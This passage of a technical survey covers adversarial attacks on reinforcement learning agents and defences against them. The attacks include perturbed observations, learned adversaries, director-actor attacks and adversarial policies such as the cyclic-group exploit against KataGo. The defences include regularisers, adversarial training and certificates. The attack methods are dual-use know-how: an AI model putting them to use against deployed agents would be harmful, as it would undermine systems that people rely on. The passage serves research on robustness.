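The victim has no such guarantee. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some stationary Markov policy, which follows a fixed rule based only on the current state, is at least as good as any other policy in every state, and it does not need to randomise. Zhang and colleagues showed that both claims can fail under attack, using an environment with three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. The agent earns 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and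 nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The adversary can make any state look like any other.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attack, when not attacked | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay, under attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
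| Always move, under attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, under attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best ordinary policy moves in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns nothing under attack because the adversary shows it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in either of the others. The same approach works against any deterministic policy that moves in some states and stays in others. The only other deterministic policies are always staying and always moving, and both earn less from state 1 than tossing a coin does.

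No policy of this kind is best from every state. To earn the full 100 from state 2, the victim must stay whatever it observes, since the adversary could show it anything there. But a victim that always stays earns nothing from state 1, where choosing by coin toss would earn 50. The theory does not determine which state should count for more.

The adversary sees the true state, so it has a best strategy. The victim sees only the current false observation, so it may not have one. It may do better by remembering earlier observations and actions, which can show that the current observation is implausible.

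*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by four of the same researchers, gave an example of this. An agent had to cross a small grid to a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary could shift the agent's observed position by one cell. The ordinary best policy always reached the target when there was no attack, but it repeatedly walked into a trap when attacked. A policy with a memory of eight internal states, computed for that adversary, avoided nearly all the harm.

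The grid agent used an exact table of actions, not a neural network. A policy can therefore be fragile simply because it treats every observation as accurate, even if it computes everything correctly.

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. If no allowed observation changes the policy's action probabilities much, the strongest adversary cannot lower the return much either:

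largest loss of return ≤ α × largest change in the policy

The change in the policy is measured by total variation distance, the largest shift in the probability of any group of actions. The constant is α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802. Returns can then range only from −100 to 100, so the bound is useful only when no probability can shift by more than about one percentage point. The bound gives designers a reason to train policies that react little to small changes in the observation, but it is not an estimate of how much a real agent would lose.

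### Learning the attack by trial and error

An exact solution is possible only when there are few states. For larger problems, the 2021 paper trained a neural network as the adversary.

1. The network receives the true state s and outputs a change.
2. The program adds the change to s and cuts the result back to the allowed set.
3. The victim acts on this altered observation, and the environment moves on from s.
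4. The adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward.
5. After a batch of steps, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the adversary's network.

The adversary only has to play many times against an unchanging victim and see the true states and rewards. It does not need the victim's gradients. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing the result because a trained network may fall short of the best strategy that the theory guarantees.

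The learned adversary was tested on four simulated robots whose policies were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The robots earn rewards for moving forward. Earlier strong attacks made some of them stop, which left them with a small positive return. The learned adversary made two of the robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, run backwards.

### Separating the plan from the perturbation

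Learning an attack directly is hard when observations are large. In Pong, the attacker would have to choose 28,224 numbers at every step, while the victim chooses among six actions. Sun and colleagues therefore divided the attacker's work between a "director", which learns what to make the victim do, and an "actor", which computes how to make the victim do it.

1. The director sees the true state and names a target action.
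2. The actor uses the gradient of the victim's network to find an allowed observation that favours the target action over all others as strongly as possible.
3. The victim acts on that observation, whether or not it takes the target action.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and learns from it.

The director's problem is about as small as the victim's own. The director learns from experience which actions the actor can cause within the budget, because it gains nothing by choosing one that the actor cannot cause. Lin and colleagues' earlier enchanting attack also planned actions first and then searched for changes to the image. But it needed a target state and a network that predicts the screen, whereas the director needs only the victim's rewards.

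The strongest attack is still possible under this division, because a false observation affects the game only through the action it leads the victim to take. Two false observations that lead to the same action therefore do the same harm.

The attack changes slightly when the victim chooses its actions at random. The director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, such as towards the second action and away from the first, and the actor pushes as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that at least one strongest attack always pushes to this limit. At any one step, the expected return is the average of the actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, so if a small shift in some direction lowers it, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it further.

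These proofs show that solving the divided problem perfectly would produce the strongest attack. In practice, the director may end up with a poor plan, and Sun and colleagues' actor took only one step of the fast gradient sign method.

### Simple and learned attacks on the same victims

Sun and colleagues attacked the same four robots as the 2021 study, with the same budgets. They compared their method with random noise, the directly learned adversary and two simpler attacks from the 2020 paper. One picks the observation that changes the victim's action most. The other, Robust Sarsa, learns the value of each action under the victim's fixed policy, then looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest value.

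| Average return | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Largest change of action | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Adversary learned directly | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Director and actor | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

The Walker keeps almost two thirds of its return under the attack that changes its action most, but less than a quarter under a learned attack. Testing it with only the first attack would therefore overstate its robustness. Robust Sarsa comes fairly close to the learned attacks on the Walker, although it considers only one action at a time. Its action values include the later effects of that action but do not account for further attacks.

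Robust Sarsa also corrects a mistake in an earlier attack, one that could not occur in attacks on classifiers. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues looked for an observation that leads to a low-value action. According to Zhang and colleagues, that attack calculated the action's value in the false state, when it should have used the true state, because the environment is still in that state. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected version worked better.

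Splitting the attack into a director and an actor should help most when observations are large, and the results on the robots are consistent with this. The split attack had its biggest advantage on the Ant, whose state has 111 numbers. On the HalfCheetah, whose state has 17, the directly learned adversary did more harm, so Sun and colleagues' claim that their method "universally" outperforms earlier ones is not quite right.

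The contrast was greater on Atari games, where observations are images. The table shows the average scores of DQN agents. The second attack, by Huang and colleagues, makes the victim's preferred action less likely, and the third steers the victim toward the action with the lowest Q-value.

| Average score | Pong (ε = 0.0002) | Boxing (ε = 0.001) | Road Runner (ε = 0.0005) | Freeway (ε = 0.0003) |
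|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 96 | 46,278 | 34 |
| Random noise | 21 | 95 | 44,725 | 34 |
| Away from the best action | −10 | 53 | 17,012 | 12 |
| Towards the lowest Q-value | 14 | 88 | 5,765 | 15 |
| Adversary learned directly | 20 | 94 | 43,615 | 34 |
| Director and actor | −21 | 19 | 0 | 9 |

The directly learned adversary did hardly more harm than random noise, though it had as many training steps as the director. The theory guarantees that a strongest adversary exists, but not that anyone can find it in a reasonable time. In every game but Road Runner, aiming for the lowest Q-value did less harm than making the victim avoid its best action. This is probably because an attack with such a tiny budget often cannot make the victim take its worst action, and aiming only for that action then achieves nothing.

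Planning did not always add much. On a DQN that played Seaquest, the director and actor cut the score from 10,650 to 2,304, while an improved version of Huang and colleagues' attack, which does not plan, cut it to 2,337. That difference is far smaller than the variation between episodes.

The budgets were even less realistic than Huang and colleagues', since a change of 0.0002 is only about a twentieth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Both kinds of learned attack assume that the attacker can alter every observation and practise against the victim over many episodes. The director and actor also need access to the victim's network. Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without it could develop the attack on another policy and transfer it, but did not test this.

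A designer testing an agent's worst case already has all of this access, so learned attacks are much better suited to that purpose than to predicting what an outsider would do. Learned attacks still give only a lower bound on the agent's vulnerability, since a better-trained adversary might reduce the return further.

### Choosing which parts of the observation to alter

Attackers of agents have also looked for ways to distribute the perturbation budget within a single observation. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed the state-adversarial process, argue that most attacks using the victim's gradient waste effort on numbers that hardly matter to the task. They illustrate this with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without hitting hazards. The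 robot strayed a little but still reached the goal when they spread the changes evenly over all its sensor readings. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front of it, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

Leaving some numbers unchanged helps an attacker more under an l2 budget, which the paper describes as the usual choice for this kind of robot, than under an l∞ budget. Under an l∞ budget, it makes the attack harder to notice but does not allow larger changes elsewhere.

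Their method, STAR, learns to give each number in the observation a weight between "alter" and "leave alone". It also penalises changes that do not contribute to the harm, so that each change is more efficient. Its training objective also rewards a close statistical link between the changes, the states and the victim's actions. Like the director, this reward is meant to influence where the victim goes next, leading it through a wide range of states, including ones where it is especially vulnerable.

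Zhang, Duan and colleagues report that STAR outperforms earlier attacks. They also question the common practice of measuring an attack by how much it changes the victim's behaviour, because the new behaviour may work just as well. In Sun and colleagues' results, for example, the attack designed to change the policy as much as possible lowered one Pong agent's average score only from 20 to 18.

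## Training policies to withstand perturbed observations, 2017 to 2026

Adversarial training is the main defence that has remained effective for image classifiers, so researchers soon tried it on agents. The obvious method is to attack an agent's observations while it learns, but otherwise train it with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. This usually produced agents that were still easy to attack, and some never learned their task. Later methods took more account of how agents learn.

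### Why adversarial training does not carry over

A classifier can be trained on attacked images with their original labels, because an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such labels to learn from. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns partly from its own estimates of future reward, which are poor for much of training, and attacks on its observations distort them further.

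An agent also collects its own training data. A classifier that fails on an attacked image still gets the same training images in the next round, but a robot that keeps falling over collects very little experience of walking. If the attacks start before it has learned to walk, it may never learn.

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of attacking simulated robots during half of their training steps. When tested without an attack, the one-legged Hopper earned a return of 174, compared with 3,168 after ordinary training, and the Walker earned −11, compared with 4,620. On Pong, a DQN trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10 when it was not attacked and −21, the worst possible score, when it was.

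### A separate network for learning the task

In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) trained two networks, a Q-network that learns the game and a "student" that learns to resist attacks.

1. The student plays the game, and the program stores what happens.
2. The Q-network learns Q-values from the stored screens in the usual way.
3. For each stored screen, the program looks up the action that the Q-network prefers.
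4. It alters the screen to turn the student away from its current choice, then trains the student to pick the Q-network's action on the altered screen.

The Q-network's choice on the unaltered screen serves as the missing label, so the fourth step is ordinary adversarial training of a classifier. The Q-network can learn from the student's games as long as the student tries enough different actions. After training, only the student plays. The student's protection comes from training on attacked screens rather than from copying another network, so this method is not defensive distillation.

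Fischer and colleagues tested the student with four-step projected gradient descent and an l∞ budget of 0.004, about one brightness step. The table shows average scores over 15 episodes.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Student, no attack | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33 | 0 | 29 | 28 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3 | 113 | 121 |
| Boxing | 96 | −3 | 93 | 70 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

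The student kept most of its score under attack in all four games. On Bank Heist, its score without an attack was only half the DQN's, but scores in that game vary so much that 15 episodes are a small sample. Both agents also played Bank Heist poorly. An ordinary DQN that Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames instead of 4 million scored 1,308.

### Keeping the action stable

Zhang and colleagues had proved that an attack cannot lower the return much if no allowed observation changes the policy's action probabilities much. In the same 2020 paper, they turned this result into a training method. The agent learns from unaltered observations, but the training objective includes a penalty, or regulariser, for unstable actions:

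minimise [ordinary loss] + κ Σ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

The sum runs over the states the agent visits, and B(s) is the set of false observations the attacker may show in state s. D measures how much the action probabilities change, and κ sets the weight of the penalty.

A robot's policy usually draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s). For a single action with standard deviation σ, the penalty is

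D = (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ²

If the worst false observation moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.7 and σ is 0.5, D is 0.08. For a DQN, the penalty pushes the preferred action's Q-value above all the others by a small margin for every allowed observation.

Computing the penalty requires finding the worst false observation. A plain gradient search cannot start from the true state, because D is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the search or calculated an upper bound on how far the network's output could move, since lowering that bound also limits the true worst case.

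The table compares ordinary agents with regularised ones. The robot results use the noisy search and the most damaging of five attacks. The Atari results use the upper-limit method and ten-step projected gradient descent with a budget of 1/255.

| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Regularised, no attack | Regularised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
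| Walker | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Pong | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,235 | 1,232 |

### Training against a learned opponent

A regulariser makes the network steadier but does not teach the agent to plan for an attack. Another approach is to train an adversary alongside the agent. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, had done this for a different reason. Robots trained in simulation often fail in the real world, where friction and weight differ from the simulator's. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that such differences act like extra forces, so they trained an adversary to push the robot at certain points, such as the Hopper's foot. The objective is

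max over μ of min over ν of the expected sum of r(s, a¹, a²)

Here μ is the agent's policy, a¹ is the agent's action, ν is the adversary's policy, and a² is the force the adversary applies. The program trains the agent against a fixed adversary, then trains the adversary against the fixed agent, and repeats. The designer has to limit the force, because a strong enough adversary can make the task impossible.

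The agent sees the true state and the push physically moves the robot, so this is not an observation attack. Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with 50 policies for each. Tested without an adversary, their best adversarially trained HalfCheetah policy earned 5,444, compared with 5,093 after ordinary training, and their best Walker policy earned 5,854, compared with 5,418. Returns were about the same on the Hopper, a swimming robot and a pole balanced on a cart. When they then trained a new adversary against each finished policy, the adversarially trained policies did better than the ordinary ones. They also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

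Later work found weaknesses in this method. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that training with one adversary protects fairly well against random noise in the agent's actions, but training with a group of adversaries works better against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent and attack so strongly that training becomes unstable. Researchers have added constraints to prevent this, but these need extra tuning and computation.

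In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied the same alternating scheme to observations, using their learned adversary. The agent's task is harder here than in Pinto and colleagues' version because a single false observation may not reveal the true state, so Zhang and colleagues gave the policy an LSTM as memory, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

They tested each agent against six types of attack, including hundreds of separately trained adversaries. For each method and robot, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the return without an attack, then the return under the most damaging attack.

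| Training | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| Regulariser | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Adversary | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| Adversary, with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
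| Adversary, memory and regulariser | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory does little for an agent that was never trained against an attack. The adversary and the regulariser work best together, especially on the Ant, whose observations have the most dimensions. On the Hopper, strengthening the regulariser by increasing κ never worked as well as training with an adversary, and the largest κ cut the return without an attack to 1,436.

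Sun and colleagues repeated the alternating training with their director and actor as the adversary. Their agents resisted that attack much better than Zhang and colleagues' agents did, but did slightly worse against the directly learned adversary. An agent's robustness therefore depends partly on which attacker it trained against.

### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an adversary roughly doubles the cost of training. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, avoid this by teaching the agent a second set of action values, which assume that the attacker will interfere at every later step:

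W(s, a) = r + γ min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′)

A(s′) is the set of actions that the attacker could make the policy choose in the next state s′. This rule assumes that the agent will take the worst action in that set, rather than the best available action as in ordinary Q-learning. The program finds A(s′) by calculating bounds on the network's outputs. These bounds are loose, so the set may include actions that the attacker cannot cause, which makes the estimate too pessimistic.

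Liang and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent walking home past a bomb. Suppose the short path is worth 10 and a longer one is worth 8. One wrong step on the short path hits the bomb and reduces the value to −10, while a wrong step on the long path causes a detour and reduces it to 6. Ordinary training leads the agent to take the short path, but W favours the long one. A regulariser alone would not make this distinction, because it makes the agent's actions more consistent without accounting for their consequences.

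The full objective combines the ordinary value with W and a regulariser that carries more weight in states with a wide gap between the best and worst Q-values. This gap, similar to the one Lin and colleagues had used to decide when to attack, indicates where the agent most needs protection.

Liang and colleagues report that their method earns 20 per cent more return on the Walker under the strongest attack than Sun and colleagues' training method, with about half the training steps. The robot trained with their method learned to lower its body, whereas the one trained against the director and actor hopped on one leg, which may be a sign that it had adapted too closely to that attacker. The next table shows average scores on two Atari games at a budget of 3/255. Each cell gives the score without an attack, under projected gradient descent, and under the director and actor.

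| Training | Pong | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 / −21 / −19 | 1,308 / 0 / 102 |
| Regulariser | 21 / 21 / 18.7 | 1,245 / 1,176 / 489 |
| Worst-case values | 21 / 21 / 19.7 | 1,220 / 1,214 / 754 |

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks failed. The simplest kind covers one decision at a time. If pixel x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must give a value between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each action's score. If the lowest possible score of the preferred action is higher than the highest possible score of every other action, no allowed change to the observation can alter the choice.

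Fischer and colleagues trained a second version of their student to make such proofs possible. The largest change they could certify averaged between 1.1 and 2.0 brightness steps, depending on the game, compared with almost zero for an ordinary DQN. They concluded that the student was provably robust to changes of one step, but an average above 1 does not guarantee this for every frame. Training for certification also lowered the average score from 20 to 5 on Pong and from 9,407 to 5,167 on Road Runner.

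At a perturbation budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of their regularised DQN on Pong and Freeway, 98.4 per cent on Bank Heist and 47.5 per cent on Road Runner. On Pong, this also guarantees the score, because an attacker cannot change any of the agent's actions. On Bank Heist, about 16 in every 1,000 actions remain open to attack. A single changed action can take the agent to states it did not visit in the certified games, where Liang and colleagues point out that it may be far more vulnerable. For robots, whose actions are continuous, this kind of certificate only limits how much an attacker can change an action.

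In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered a guaranteed return impossible for most tasks, because the environments are too complex. Kumar and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, later derived certificates for policies from randomized smoothing, which avoids modelling the environment. The agent adds normally distributed noise to each observation before acting. Suppose it reaches a certain return in a share p of its episodes without an attack. Under an attack, that share is still at least

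Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, B is the l2 norm of the attacker's changes over the whole episode, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If p is 0.99 and B equals σ, the agent still reaches that return in at least 91 per cent of episodes.

The guarantee covers the noisy agent, which may play worse than the original. B also grows with episode length. Changing all 28,224 numbers in Pong's input by 1/255 for 1,000 steps gives a B of about 21, and noise of that size would obscure pixels that range from 0 to 1. Smoothing can therefore guarantee a return only against attacks much smaller in total than those the one-step certificates cover on Pong.

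### Whether the defences held up

Early adversarial training for agents worked as poorly as many defences for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested a 2018 method by Pattanaik and colleagues that trains agents on gradient attacks. Under the strongest attack of 2021, an agent trained this way earned a reward of 291 on the Hopper task, less than half the 636 earned by an ordinary agent.

The learned adversary of 2021 reduced the returns of regularised agents further than the strongest earlier attack had, but all four robots still did much better than ordinary agents facing the same adversary. The Ant's return fell from 3,412 under the earlier attack to 2,511 under the new one, and the Walker's fell from 3,668 to 2,908. The Hopper's and HalfCheetah's fell by less than 10 per cent.

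The result on Bank Heist is more worrying. The regularised agent kept 94 per cent of its score under projected gradient descent but only 39 per cent under the director and actor. Zhang and colleagues had checked their Atari agents by increasing the gradient attack from 10 to 50 steps, and the scores fell no further. That check is sensible for a classifier, but extra steps only strengthen the attack on each separate observation and do not make it plan ahead. The drop does not contradict the certificates, because the attack used three times the certified budget.

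The directly learned adversary is useful as a test because it does not use the victim's gradients, so a defence cannot defeat it by masking them. It can still miss the worst case. A regularised Walker kept a return of 2,908 against it in 2021, but the 2020 paper had reported only 2,076 under attack for one with the same budget and the same ordinary return, 4,487. Independent testing has also played a smaller part here than for classifiers, where Carlini and others broke many defences designed by other groups. Zhang's group designed both the regulariser and the adversary that weakened it, and Sun co-wrote the paper on worst-case values.

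The effect of robust training on ordinary performance varies by task. The regularised HalfCheetah agent kept 83 per cent of its return under attack, but its return without an attack was about half that of an ordinary agent. Adding the adversary and memory recovered most of that loss. The Humanoid agent, which is hard to train, did better with the regulariser even without an attack, so the regulariser may also make learning more stable.

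All the defences against false observations assume that the attacker keeps each false observation within a fixed distance of the true one. Liang and colleagues note that an attacker could instead place a conspicuous patch in the agent's view, and leave defences against such patches to future work.

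## Attacking through an opponent's behaviour, 2020 to 2026

To alter an agent's observations directly, an attacker needs access to its sensors or to the data sent from them to its network. Most people who share an environment with an agent lack this access. A driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by swerving in front of the car, but cannot edit individual pixels or erase a building from the image. A trader can place orders that appear in a rival program's market data, but cannot change anyone else's orders.

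*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019, presented at a conference in 2020) limits the attacker to controlling another player in the victim's environment, so the attacker can affect the victim only through what that player does. An adversarial policy is a way of playing that makes the victim fail. The attack has no perturbation budget because the rules of the game and the laws of physics already limit the attacker, who may make any legal move, however strange.

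### Turning two players into one

When two players learn at once, the best move for each depends on what the other is learning. Gleave and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the victim's policy stays fixed, as it does when a company tests a system, freezes it and releases it. If the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b, the chance of reaching state s′ from state s is p(s′ | s, a, b). With a fixed victim policy π, the attacker can average over what the victim might do:

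p′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) p(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the victim's actions b

The attacker's choice is now the only one on the right-hand side, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, as in Zhang and colleagues' observation attacks. Here, however, the attacker's action is a real move that changes the true state instead of a false observation, and the reward is for winning.

Rock-paper-scissors shows what an attacker gains when the victim's strategy is fixed. If the victim plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an attacker who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter. The attacker does not have to guess how the victim will adapt. In a larger game, the attacker does not know the victim's policy π and has to learn by playing. Gleave and colleagues allowed the attacker unlimited games against the victim but no access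 to its weights.

### Robots that win lying down

The victims were simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies or earlier versions of its opponents. They had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing.

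In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The blocker that Bansal and colleagues had trained won 47 per cent of the time, while the adversary won 86 per cent in the same role. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary also stayed on the ground when it played goalkeeper in a penalty shoot-out.

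In sumo, a wrestler loses by falling, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than ordinary trained opponents won.

The attack did poorly when four-legged robots wrestled. Gleave and colleagues link this to the size of the observation, since the adversary's joint positions make up 24 of the numbers a humanoid victim receives but only 15 for a four-legged one. This fits work on classifiers, where more inputs give an attacker more ways to cause an error. But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of observation size.

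### Blindfolding the victim

The adversary might have won simply by blocking the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. They left everything else unchanged, including the adversary's policy.

The masked runner beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games. The adversary could still have obstructed it physically, so the runner's earlier defeats came from what it saw, not from obstruction. Against the ordinary blocker, masking hurt the runner, and the blocker's share of wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. The runner therefore benefits from seeing a normal opponent, and the adversary exploits its dependence on that view. The other games showed a similar trend, though less clearly.

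The test shows that the failure lies in how the runner responds to its observations, but not why the network responds so badly. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and found that it was very different from the activity normal opponents produce.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely prevented this. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had. Unlike the first, they won through physical interference, lying where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining may have removed some of the original weakness.

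### An attack on a superhuman player

These robots were worse than people at their games, so their failures might have reflected general incompetence. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the best Go program available to the public. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of it. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

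KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then uses tree search to explore possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions explored. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search is about as good as a weak professional, and that it is better than any human beyond about 128 visits per move.

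The attacker had grey-box access, meaning it could run the victim's network on any position but could not see the network's weights or compute its gradients. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has at least this much access.

1. Start with a small network with random weights, and have it play against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, take its own likely moves from its own network, but take KataGo's likely replies from KataGo's network. An ordinary Go program would assume that its opponent thinks as it does.
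3. Train only on the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Begin with an early, weak version of KataGo, and move to a stronger one each time the adversary wins often enough. After reaching the latest version, increase its search step by step to 131,072 visits.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used only 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary got KataGo to pass, then passed in reply when it was ahead under the scoring rules in force. KataGo had trained on these rules and Wang and colleagues had configured it to use them, though the win looks like a technicality because human players would have agreed that many of the adversary's stones were dead and removed them before counting. Wang and colleagues fixed the weakness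 by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, and the adversary then lost every game. Repeating the whole attack on the patched program produced a second adversary, which exploited a much more serious weakness.

### The ring that KataGo cannot judge

The second adversary sets up a small group of stones that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the stones inside it, but usually plays elsewhere until it is too late. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

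| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so search is not a practical defence, though more of it does help somewhat. Of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move against an earlier, weaker version of the adversary, it found a winning move in eight when the search was raised from 1,600 to 500,000 visits. The final adversary had learned to set traps that take longer to close, and in five positions from its games KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

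David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs misjudge groups that form a loop, which are very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by changing the colour of one stone to break the loop without changing which groups were safe or who was ahead. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### Why amateurs beat the adversary

The adversary plays Go badly. Wang and colleagues let the public play against it online for a month, and over more than 2,300 games it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points.

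The adversary's strategy gives away most of the board in exchange for capturing one large ring of stones. In a typical game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before the tenth move. The plan fails if the opponent saves the ring, which anyone with a few months' experience would probably do. The adversary trained only against KataGo, so little in its training rewarded moves that work against anyone else. As a result, KataGo beats professionals and loses to the adversary, but amateurs beat the adversary. In games against people, the adversary's search still modelled the opponent as KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much.

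The attack also sometimes works on other superhuman programs. Without further training, and while still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People transferred the strategy much more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help, against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs.

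### Three defences, 2022 to 2024

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new version, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

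In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for more than twice as long. They also tried two defences of their own.

In the first, they alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network. This type of network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that it might therefore learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays as well as the top human players when it uses 32,768 visits.

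The table shows how newly trained adversaries performed. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary with that used to train its victim. The adversary's figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
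| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

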